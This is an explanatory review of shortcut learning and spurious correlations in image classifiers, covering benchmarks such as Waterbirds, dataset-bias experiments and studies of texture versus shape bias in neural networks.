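# Spurious correlations in image datasets, shortcut learning, and what embodied data might change

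## What is a shortcut, and how can anyone tell?

An image classifier is a program that names what a photograph shows. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn their rules from large collections of labelled examples, and these are not always the rules their developers wanted. The usual example is a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) submitted three photographs of cows to ClarifAI, a commercial recognition service, and printed its five most confident labels for each. The labels for a cow on an alpine pasture included "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. The labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", with no animal among them. The labels for the third photograph, also taken by the sea, included "mammal" but not "cow".

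The obvious explanation is that most photographs of cows contain grass, so the network behind the service learned to treat grass as part of the evidence for a cow. Three photographs are not enough to establish this, because the cows by the sea may have been smaller in the frame or oddly lit. Understanding what would establish it requires knowing a little about how a network learns its rule.

### Training and testing

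The raw material is a set of images x₁, …, xₙ, each with a label y₁, …, yₙ that a person has usually supplied. The classifier is a function f with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as θ. A loss function ℓ turns each answer into a penalty, small when the network gives the right label high confidence and large when it does not. Standard training looks for weights that make the average penalty small:

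L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The training program lowers the loss by gradient descent. It works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times, usually on a small batch of images at each step. The loss formula includes images and labels but not the reasons a label is right, so the model can learn to use any property of the images that lowers the loss.

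A network with enough weights can memorise its training images, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. Developers therefore split their images at random, train on one part and test on the other. Because the split is random, the test images are new to the network but similar in kind to the training images. This is an in-distribution test, and most published accuracy figures come from one. An out-of-distribution test uses images that differ systematically from the training images, such as cows on beaches.

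### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a toy problem in which nothing is hidden. Each image shows a star or a moon, and the network has to tell which. In the training images the stars always sit at the top right or the bottom left, the moons at the top left or the bottom right. The moons are also smaller. At least three rules therefore get every training image right:

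- go by the shape;
- count the white pixels, and answer "star" if there are many;
- go by the location.

The researchers trained a plain network of three fully connected layers, in which every pixel has its own weights. It did very well on new images with the same layout as the training images, but no better than random guessing on images where location was no longer correlated with shape.

The fall to chance accuracy is what a rule based on location alone would produce. A network that had combined shape with location would have kept part of its accuracy, and one that counted pixels would have kept nearly all of it, as long as the moons were still the smaller objects. The location rule is easy to compute for a network with a separate weight on every pixel, even though neither "top" nor "right" determines the label by itself. The network can add up the brightness in the two star corners, subtract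 the brightness in the two moon corners, and use the sign of the result. Geirhos and colleagues point out that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have used location in this way. Which of several fitting rules a network learns depends on how reliably each feature indicates the label in the training data (its predictivity) and how easily the network can extract and use it (its availability).

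People shown these pictures automatically sort them by shape, though nothing in the training images favours shape over location. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, an essay for general readers by three of the same researchers, argues that both are valid solutions to the problem as posed, so there is no reason to expect a network to prefer the one people choose.

Geirhos and colleagues build on this example to classify decision rules into nested sets. Of all possible rules, only some fit the training images. Some of those also work on new images of the same kind, and even fewer work when the kind of image changes.

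| Kind of rule | Training images | In-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | fails | fails | fails | Answer "star" whenever any pixel is white |
| Overfitting solution | works | fails | fails | Look the image up in a stored list of training images |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails | Go by location, or by the number of white pixels |
| Intended solution | works | works | works | Go by shape |

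A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data and fails once someone breaks the link it depends on. An in-distribution test cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, because two rules can differ in accuracy by at most the share of test images on which they give different answers. In the stars and moons example, shape and location give the same answer on every image with the training layout, so that share is zero, and both rules would get the same score even on a million such images. More training images of the same kind would not force a choice between the rules either. Bell and Wang (2024) observe in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which of them the training procedure finds.

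Out-of-distribution tests can distinguish between rules that fit the training data equally well, but only if they change a cue that one of the rules relies on. Randomising the size of the objects makes the pixel-counting rule fail, but the location rule still works. A network that passes such a test may still depend on another shortcut, based on a cue that the test didn't change. Geirhos and colleagues say a good test needs a clear shift from the training data, a well-defined right answer, and enough difficulty that most current models struggle. White noise would be a clear shift from training photographs, but it has no right label.

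### Spurious for what purpose?

The properties that make up an image are harder to separate in photographs than in the case of stars and moons. A picture of a cow depends on the animal, its pose, the camera position, the light, and the ground. These are factors of variation, properties of a scene that together produce the image and can each change while the others stay the same. The label "cow" is meant to track only the animal, and the properties that make it a cow, such as its shape, are the core features. In a collection of photographs, the factors seldom vary freely; cows, for example, usually appear with grass. A link between a cue such as grass and the label is a spurious correlation if it fails to hold in the situations the model is meant for. The correlation is a property of the data, whereas a shortcut is something a trained network adopts, and networks trained on the same data may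 not all adopt it.

Grass in a photograph does make a cow more likely, and a program that relied on this would seldom go wrong when sorting snapshots from the Alps. People use context too. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments in which people react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, though their accuracy drops much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing. The correlation between grass and cows becomes spurious when someone wants the program to recognize cows in other places, such as on a beach.

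Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the intended task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a correlation as spurious if it connects the label with a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. If the task is to sort birds into landbirds and waterbirds by their characteristics, the water behind a duck is irrelevant. If the task were to sort them by habitat, the water would be relevant, and the correlation between the label and the duck's own features would be spurious.

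There are other definitions, and they disagree. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. Tidal range correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so the correlation is spurious by this definition, yet it is useful, and a model that predicted tides from brightness might do reasonably well. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that the strength of a correlation should not determine whether it is spurious, since a spurious correlation can be perfect. The stars and moons example supports this objection, because location predicted the label in every training image.

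In a first sample of 65 machine-learning papers, Bell and Wang found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers mostly objected to a correlation on one of four other grounds: it was irrelevant to the task, it would not generalise to new data, a human would not use it, or it was socially harmful. A correlation can be objectionable on one of these grounds but not another. For example, a pixel pattern too faint for humans to see might still generalise well. Failure to generalise is arguably the easiest of the four to measure, because an experimenter can break the correlation and count the errors.

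### Waterbirds

For that kind of measurement, it helps to know exactly how strong the link is. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) set the strength themselves when they built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They started with an existing collection of bird photographs, each with a species label and a pixel-by-pixel outline of the bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and mallards, "waterbird" and every other species "landbird". They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from another collection, showing either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both.

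Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The counts below come from *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses the dataset, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
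| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |

The landbirds on water and the waterbirds on land are the minority groups, in which the background points to the wrong label. Together they make up 240 of the 4,795 training images. A program that ignored the bird and answered "waterbird" whenever it detected water, and "landbird" otherwise, would be right on 95% of images mixed in the training proportions but wrong on every image in the minority groups.

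Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy alongside the average. This is the model's accuracy on the combination of label and cue where it does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, that had been pretrained on other images. With ordinary training to minimise the average loss, the network classified all the training images correctly, including those in the minority groups. On the test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, where random guessing between the two possible labels would give about 50%.

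The test set is balanced but the training set is not, so Sagawa and colleagues computed the accuracy for each of the four groups and weighted the figures by the groups' shares of the training set. The 97.3% average is thus an estimate of accuracy on an in-distribution test. The weighting also explains how the average can be so far above the 60.0%, since a network that misclassified every waterbird on land would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

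The result does not fit neatly into one row of the table of decision rules. A rule based only on background would have scored zero in its worst group, so the network had evidently learned something about birds. But it classified the exceptions perfectly in training and then failed on about four in ten new images from its worst group, which looks more like memorising exceptions than recognising waterbirds on any background. A similar gap appears in ordinary photographs of celebrities, where the label was hair colour and the cue was gender. Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men.

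To measure worst-group accuracy, someone must first suspect the cue and record its value for every test image, so the measure can confirm a suspected shortcut but not find an unsuspected one. Waterbirds also has limits as a test of remedies, though papers still use it, including *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

### Shortcuts in animals

Shortcut learning is not unique to machines. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, which was surprising because the rat's retina supports at best crude colour vision. The rats turned out to be smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to distinguish the colours disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. The story comes from one scientist's personal communication about events some decades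 ago, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

Better documented cases come from animal experiments. D'Amato and Van Sant (1988), in *The Person Concept in Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, trained seven capuchin monkeys to respond differently to slides with and without people, and the monkeys did the same with new slides at first sight. A single feature, the colour red, appears to have determined the sorting, rather than a concept of a person. Minini and Jeffery (2006), in *Do rats use shape to solve "shape discriminations"?*, trained rats to tell triangles from squares and found that the rats compared the brightness in the lower part of what they saw instead of using shape.

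Zoccolan (2015), in *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats*, explains why earlier experiments could easily have missed this. The lower half of a bright square contains more light than the lower half of a bright triangle, even after both figures are enlarged, shifted or dimmed equally. A rat that relies on this difference will pass all of those tests and seem to recognize the shapes. But Zoccolan also reviews work in which Simpson and Gaffan showed rats pairs of scenes with objects approximately matched for area, brightness and total light. The rats still told the scenes apart, apparently by shape.

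## How do spurious correlations get into collections of photographs?

Sagawa and colleagues chose the strength of the correlation in Waterbirds, but nobody chooses it in ordinary collections. Someone takes a picture, a website hosts it, and researchers later find it, keep it and label it. Any of these steps can accidentally link a cue to a label.

### The world and the photographer

Cows stand on grass and boats float on water, so even a perfectly representative sample of photographs would link these objects to their backgrounds. How well the background predicts the label also depends on the other pictures in the collection. Suppose it has 100 photographs of boats, all on water, and 1,000 photographs of other things. If 20 of the others show water, such as an empty lake or river, a picture with water has an 83% chance of containing a boat. If 400 of them do, the chance falls to 20%.

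In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) argued that a "lazy classifier" needs many pictures of water without boats to learn to recognize the boat rather than the water. They also found signs that popular collections didn't have varied enough examples without the target object. They trained car and person detectors on one collection at a time, then replaced the test examples that lacked the target object with a mixture from six collections. Performance fell by 15 to 22% for three of the six.

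Photographers' habits can also introduce spurious correlations. Torralba and Efros noted that the object is almost always in the centre of the picture, and that almost all the mugs in a Google image search had the handle on the right. A network can use a habit as a cue if it is peculiar to one class. For example, if mugs face right and teapots face both ways, a handle on the right is evidence for a mug. A habit that applies equally to every class doesn't help a network predict the label, though a network trained on centred objects may do badly on objects near the edge.

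### Search, selection and labels

ImageNet dominated image recognition for about a decade. Its makers searched the web for the name of each class, then paid people to decide which results to keep. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, investigated how that second step affects which pictures end up in the dataset. They built a substitute from LAION, a set of 400 million web images with captions, and used only the captions to choose pictures. Each caption had to contain the class name and be close to its dictionary definition. Networks trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on the substitute than on ImageNet.

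The new pictures were apparently no harder, since CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, did about equally well on both sets. But the new pictures were more varied, and the networks did worst on the most varied classes. Shirali and Hardt's explanation is that an annotator who looks at a picture can reject it for anything in it, whereas selection by caption cannot depend on details the caption leaves out. In line with this, ImageNet-style pictures that fewer annotators had approved looked more like the caption-selected ones.

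Selection of this kind could easily strengthen a spurious correlation. Suppose 90% of cow photographs show grass, and annotators keep 95% of those but only half of the rest, because a cow on a beach looks like a poor example of a cow. Grass then appears in 94% of the photographs they keep. These numbers are invented. Shirali and Hardt measured how similar the images in a class are, but not what is in their backgrounds.

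Automatic filters can also skew a collection. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) compared three large web collections. DataComp had the fewest different objects per image, possibly because its makers had filtered for images that resembled ImageNet's. YFCC, which comes entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr, had more outdoor scenes and people, which are common subjects of the photos uploaded there.

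Labels can also introduce spurious correlations, because categories are often vague. One annotator writes "grass" where another writes "lawn", and *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) adds that a single name can cover objects that look quite different. Inconsistent naming is mostly noise, but it creates a spurious correlation when the choice of word is correlated with something else in the picture. For example, if the people labelling pictures of houses prefer "lawn" and those labelling pictures of hills prefer "grass", a house becomes evidence for "lawn".

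### Traces of the camera and the file

Some cues come from the way an image was captured and processed, and have nothing to do with the scene. Cameras add noise, compression adds small distortions, and resizing leaves a pattern because the software calculates new pixels from old ones. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes a simple check for such traces. The experimenter cuts a 20-by-20-pixel patch of blank background out of every image and trains a network on the patches alone.

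On Yale Faces B, a set of portraits, a network identified the person from the patch alone 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.57% for guessing. On Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images, it identified the class 30.75% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The portrait patches contain no part of a face, so the network presumably used some property of the lighting, camera or session that differed from person to person. This check shows that a cue is available, but not that a network trained on the whole portrait would rely on it.

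### Pooling

Combining photographs from different sources can also create a correlation that none of the sources had. Suppose source A supplies 1,000 sharp photographs, 90% of dogs and 10% of cats, and source B supplies 1,000 blurred photographs, 10% of dogs and 90% of cats. Sharpness doesn't vary within either source, but in the combined collection most sharp photographs show dogs and most blurred ones show cats.

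| Source | Dogs | Cats | Images that "sharp means dog" gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (sharp) | 900 | 100 | 900 |
| B (blurred) | 100 | 900 | 900 |

Sharpness doesn't vary within either source, so it can't correlate with anything there. When the sources are pooled, the rule "sharp means dog, blurred means cat" is right on 1,800 of 2,000 images, and it also scores about 90% on an in-distribution test. If each source instead had 500 dogs and 500 cats, the rule would correctly classify only the dogs from A and the cats from B, and would score 50%.

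A developer who checked only the totals would find nothing wrong, since the original pool has exactly 1,000 dogs and 1,000 cats. What matters is the mix within each source. If the sources have n_A and n_B images, and the shares of dogs are p_A and p_B, the rule's accuracy is

(n_A p_A + n_B (1 − p_B)) / (n_A + n_B)

If the sources are the same size and p_A = p_B, this equals one half. The sources therefore need the same mix of classes, but that mix doesn't have to be even. The same arithmetic applies to X-rays from several hospitals and to recordings from several robots.

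The extreme case is a collection in which each class comes from a different source. Erukude and colleagues found a mild example in Natural Images, a set of eight classes from several sources. The fruit images all had white backgrounds, so they dropped that class.

GenImage, a dataset used to train detectors of AI-generated pictures, is a more serious example. Its real photographs come from ImageNet as JPEG files, which save space by discarding some detail, while its generated images are PNG files, which discard nothing. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) suspected that the detectors had partly learned to recognise the file format. Detectors did classify more of the generated images as real after JPEG compression, but compression might have destroyed the traces that generators leave. The researchers therefore tested real, uncompressed photographs of faces, which have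 no such traces. A detector trained on one part of GenImage classified 80.45% of them as real. This rose to 94.84% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression.

Image size also correlated with the label, because each generator produces pictures of one fixed size while photographs vary. When Grommelt and colleagues removed the differences in size and format from the training data, the detectors' accuracy across generators, most of them absent from training, rose by more than 11 points. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that one detection method, tested on the original files, appeared to work better on heavily compressed images, and traces this effect to the mismatch in formats.

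### Name that dataset

A network can exploit a pool like this only if it can tell from an image which source the image came from. Torralba and Efros tested how easily a program can do this, in a game they called Name That Dataset. They took 1,000 images from each of twelve collections and trained a simple linear classifier to identify an image's collection from hand-designed summaries of colour and texture. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Some collections were about city streets and others about single objects, which might explain the result, so they repeated the test using only cars cropped from the images in five collections. The classifier was still right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101, an early set of object photographs, tended to show cars from the side, and ImageNet included many racing cars.

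Over the next decade researchers built much larger collections, partly to reduce such differences. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with YFCC, DataComp and CC, a set of 12 million captioned web images. They trained a modern network on a million images from each, and it correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. As a control, they drew three random samples from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell those apart. This network could memorise small training sets, but its accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%.

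Liu and He tested whether the network was using low-level traces rather than content. They blurred the images, added noise, distorted the colours and reduced the resolution, in both training and testing. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 81% in most of these conditions and was still 68.4% when they shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that low-level traces were not the main explanation.

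Two of their other results fit that conclusion poorly. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4% accuracy. A network with about 7,000 adjustable weights, thousands of times smaller than usual, reached 72.4%. It would be surprising if such a small network understood the content of photographs better than the researchers did.

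### How much of it is image size?

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) start from this puzzle in *What Are We Really Measuring?*. The typical image size differs among the three collections, but every image is resized to one standard size before a network receives it. Resizing leaves traces that depend on the original size, and they argue that blur and noise do not remove these traces.

In one experiment, they fed networks that had learned the three-way task 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures, each 100 pixels square, a size common in DataComp. Three networks assigned 746 to 831 of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 pixels, a size typical of CC, the networks assigned about half to CC. In another experiment, they shrank every image to 112 pixels before enlarging it to the standard 224, to weaken the traces. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. These results are good evidence that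 the networks use image size, but weaker evidence of how much they rely on it, because the textures contain no other clues and shrinking an image also destroys detail in the scene.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also trained networks on residual images, the difference between a picture and a copy shrunk and then enlarged again. Accuracy rose to 88–89%. Shrinking removes fine detail, much of it along the edges of things, so a residual also contains something like a line drawing of the scene, and they seem to go too far in treating it as a pure trace of resizing. When Zeng and colleagues gave a network only detected edges, it identified the collection 71.0% of the time.

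The 2026 paper's boldest claim is that the collections hardly differ in content. To measure content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, an encoder (a network that turns an image into a list of numbers). Its developers trained it without labels to give similar numbers for differently cropped and coloured versions of the same picture, which should make it less sensitive to size. A clustering program then sorted the images into three groups by the similarity of their numbers, without being given their source collections. Even with the most favourable matching of groups to collections, only 46.95% of images were in the right group. Saleknia and Sabokrou call this near chance, though it is almost 14 percentage points above the 33.3% expected by chance.

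But clustering can miss real differences. It groups images by the largest contrasts among them, such as people against landscapes, and all three collections contain both. A classifier can add up many small differences in proportion that no grouping would reveal. When Saleknia and Sabokrou trained a simple linear classifier on the same DINOv2 numbers, it reached 66.9% accuracy. Some of that accuracy may still come from differences in image size. In a separate test, they enlarged DataComp images with a program that sharpens them without changing their content. A linear classifier told the originals from the enlarged copies 76.6% of the time, while clustering scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. They take this as a sign that clustering ignores artefacts, but it also shows that clustering can miss a difference that the numbers contain. An encoder trained to disregard cropping may also discard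 differences in framing that a photographer would count as real.

Text descriptions of the images give better evidence about whether the collections differ in content. Zeng and colleagues had a program write a caption for every image and trained a language model to identify the collection from the caption alone. It was right 63.8% of the time with one-sentence captions and 66.1% with paragraphs. Accuracy was about 52% with only a list of the objects present. Image size could affect a caption only indirectly, for instance if the program described small pictures less accurately, so the collections evidently differ in content.

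That also makes the experts' 45.4% accuracy less puzzling. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, reached 52.9% after seeing 120 captions from each collection, well below the model trained for the task. Much of the difference in content may consist of tendencies too weak to notice by browsing. The 2026 experiments show that image size is a strong cue, but they don't show how much of the 84.7% comes from size and how much from content. The two also overlap, because product pictures and holiday photographs tend to come in different sizes.

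### From collections to class labels

Whether a cue is part of an image's content matters less for shortcut learning than this dispute suggests. Detectors used GenImage's file formats, which are purely superficial cues, because the formats correlated with the label. If one source supplied most of the dog photographs and stored larger images, traces of resizing could serve as a shortcut in the same way.

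Dataset classification doesn't measure whether a cue correlates with a class label. YFCC, CC and DataComp have no common set of classes, so the 84.7% accuracy shows only that a network could recognise an image's source if someone pooled the datasets. That is a risk only when the class mix differs between sources, because otherwise knowing the source doesn't help to predict the class.

A low score does not show that collections are free of spurious correlations either, because comparing collections cannot reveal a correlation they share. Liu and He's three random samples of YFCC were indistinguishable, yet each must contain, apart from chance variation, every correlation in YFCC. If cows in YFCC tend to stand on grass, they do so in all three samples.

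Torralba and Efros also trained car classifiers on one collection and tested them on others. The average score, on a scale where 100 is perfect, fell from 53.4 on the collection used for training to 27.5 on the others. Shortcuts could cause such a drop, but so could differences in what each collection labels as a car. They remark that if a collection's only cars are racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm trained on it will recognise a family saloon from the side.

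## How far do trained image classifiers rely on them?

When a network loses accuracy on a new image collection, it may have relied on a shortcut, or the new images may be harder. To tell which, an experimenter has to change one cue while keeping the rest of the image as similar as possible, which is easier for some cues than for others.

### Backgrounds

The cows on the beach come from a paper whose main experiment used camera traps, which are cameras fixed in one spot in the wild and triggered by heat or movement. The background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the framing. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest, covering 15 classes of animal. They trained a network on images taken at ten of these places on even days of the month. They tested it on images from odd days at the same places, and on images from nine places not used in training.

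The network misclassified 19.06% of the animals at the familiar places and 41.04% at the new ones. The two test sets had a similar overall mix of species, so the mix probably doesn't explain the difference. But each camera recorded its own mix, which made the background a clue to the animal. This is another case of the pooling problem, with each camera as a source.

When Beery and colleagues trained and tested on images cropped to a rectangular box around each animal, the error fell to 8.14% at familiar places and 19.56% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22.0 to 11.4 percentage points, as one would expect if the background had misled the network, but the error at new places was still more than double the error at familiar ones. A box includes some of the ground around the animal, and a new camera also brings a new angle, distance and type of flash. The experiment therefore shows that networks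 make more errors in new places, but not how much of the increase comes from the background. Researchers still use the images for this kind of test. *WildIng* (2026), for example, combines them with pictures from the African savanna to study changes of region.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the background by exchanging it. They placed objects from ImageNet photographs on backgrounds from other photographs. In one set of images the new background came from the same class as the object, and in another it came from a random class. Both sets contain the traces that cutting and pasting leaves behind, so those traces cancel out in the difference:

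background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random backgrounds

Networks misclassified objects because of the background, especially when the background came from a different class. They could also classify images from the background alone. The accuracy gap is a conservative measure of this reliance, because it leaves out cases where a random background lowers a network's confidence without changing its answer.

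Removing the background altogether is another option, but no replacement is entirely neutral. A plain black background, for example, is itself unusual for a cow. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses black, white and random noise as backgrounds in its object-only images.

### Objects that accompany the label

A cue can also be a separate object. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 classes of ImageNet for objects that networks mistake for the class itself. They split a network's score for class k into contributions from separate patterns:

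score_k(x) = Σ α_l(x) + constant

Each α_l measures how much pattern l adds to the score for image x. They found the patterns by applying principal component analysis to the network's last layer of features for the training images of each class. This method picks out the directions in which data vary most. One pattern for "hummingbird" was a bird feeder. A researcher looked at ten patterns per class, which took about 13 hours in total, and a second person checked the suspicious ones. The two agreed on 322 spurious patterns in 230 classes.

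Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that showed only the cue. Four ImageNet networks classified feeders without hummingbirds as hummingbirds, graffiti without trains as freight cars, and plants without koalas as koalas. Some of the feeders had bees on them, but the networks still predicted "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. These photographs were unedited, so the errors cannot come from editing traces.

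A feeder was fully visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%. But feeders appeared in no other class, so every training image with a feeder was labeled hummingbird. An in-distribution test can't show whether a classifier relies on the feeder, because it contains no feeders without hummingbirds.

To compare networks, the researchers collected 75 photographs for each of 100 cues, showing the cue without the object. They scored each network by the probability that it gives a higher class confidence to a random genuine example than to a random cue-only photograph. A perfect network would score 1, and one that could not tell the two kinds of image apart would score 0.5. Among networks trained only on the standard ImageNet classes, the average score was 0.630 for the network used in the search, 0.803 for ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network,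 and 0.882 for the best network in the main comparison.

Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four chosen networks had misclassified it, so these scores do not measure how often a feeder would fool a network in practice. The selection also makes the test harder for those four networks, including the one that scored 0.630.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tried to automate the search. They studied vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and exchange information among them. They trained a second model to describe a transformer's internal activity as a list of concepts, with only a few active at a time. They then measured how strongly each concept feeds into a class, and how often the two are active together in pictures of that class from three collections. They counted a connection as spurious if it was strong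 but the concept and class were rarely active together. The method picked out graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, the same links that Neuhaus and colleagues had found.

The connections affect the network's predictions. When Chen and colleagues neutralised the ten most strongly connected concepts for each of 50 classes, the accuracy of an ImageNet-trained transformer fell from 70% to 44%. Neutralising random concepts lowered it only to 66%. But the paper demonstrates finding spurious links on only those two classes, where the answer was already known. A person also still has to look at images to work out what each concept means.

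### Texture and shape

Fur, scales and stripes are part of the object, unlike backgrounds and bird feeders. A network that relies on them is using real features of the animal, but it may fail on a drawing, or on a coat printed with the same pattern. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) rely on texture or shape. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images in which the two cues conflicted, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant.

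People and networks sorted these images into the same 16 categories. The researchers ignored answers that matched neither cue and calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture; increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness" (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested people and networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose it 22.1% of the time, and three other networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

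Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, so the preference for texture isn't built into the architecture. Texture is useful in the original ImageNet, where a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0% of images. When the researchers trained and tested it on the repainted images, the figure was 10.0%.

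*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the conclusion. It points out that style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with the texture, and spreads them over the background as well as the object. The human participants had also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead took 800 ordinary photographs and suppressed one cue at a time. They smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, converted the pictures to grey to remove colour, and cut them into tiles and shuffled these to disrupt shape. A 3-by-3 shuffle destroys the overall outline but leaves many parts intact, while a 6-by-6 shuffle, with tiles only about 37 pixels wide, breaks up the parts too. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept.

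| Observer | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |

The standard ResNet-50 performed fairly well without texture but lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy in the 6-by-6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture retained more than twice as much accuracy, though the researchers acknowledge that this may partly be because such recipes can include image edits similar to those in the test.

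The two experiments can give different results because they measure different things. Conflict images show which cue a network follows when two cues point to different classes, while suppression measures how much accuracy the network loses when one cue is weakened. That loss depends on how much of the cue the edit removes and what else the edit damages.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that texture adds 3 points to the score of its class, shape adds 2, and the network needs 2.5 points to recognise anything. In a conflict image, the network chooses the class that matches the texture, by 3 points to 2. If we smooth away a third of the texture in an ordinary photograph, the right class still gets 2 + 2 = 4 points, so the network succeeds. Shuffling the tiles removes all of the shape and, by cutting up the surface patterns, half of the texture. That leaves 1.5 points, so the network fails. The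 suppression test therefore suggests that the network relies on shape, although texture counts for more.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this by comparing edits that do equal damage. They described every image with a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage from an edit is then

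damage = 1 − J(edited images) / J(original images)

To disrupt shape, they warped the images instead of shuffling tiles. At similar levels of damage, all five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that the networks relied more on texture than on shape.

This correction has its own weaknesses. Blurring also weakened the edges that define shape, and one measure of edge preservation fell to 0.567, where 1 means no change. The scale assumes that an edit harms the hand-designed features about as much as it harms the information a network needs. Jiang and colleagues fitted the scale to the same 800 images whose damage they then measured, which could make small displacements seem worse than they are. However, they report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation.

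A more basic problem with the conflict images is that many are hard to recognise at all, according to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). When CNNs could choose from all their usual classes, they named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so in about three-quarters of cases they named neither. The formula for shape bias discards those answers, so it would give the same value to a network that recognised 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as to one that recognised 80% and 20%. On images that were each made to show one cue clearly, the networks averaged 46% for shape and 63% for texture.

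Saying that CNNs ignore shape therefore overstates the evidence, but it is not yet clear that they mainly use it. There is much better evidence that standard ImageNet networks depend more than people do on small-scale detail. Whether that detail counts as texture or local shape depends partly on how the terms are defined. Geirhos and colleagues note that one bottle has a shape, while a picture filled with bottles has a texture.

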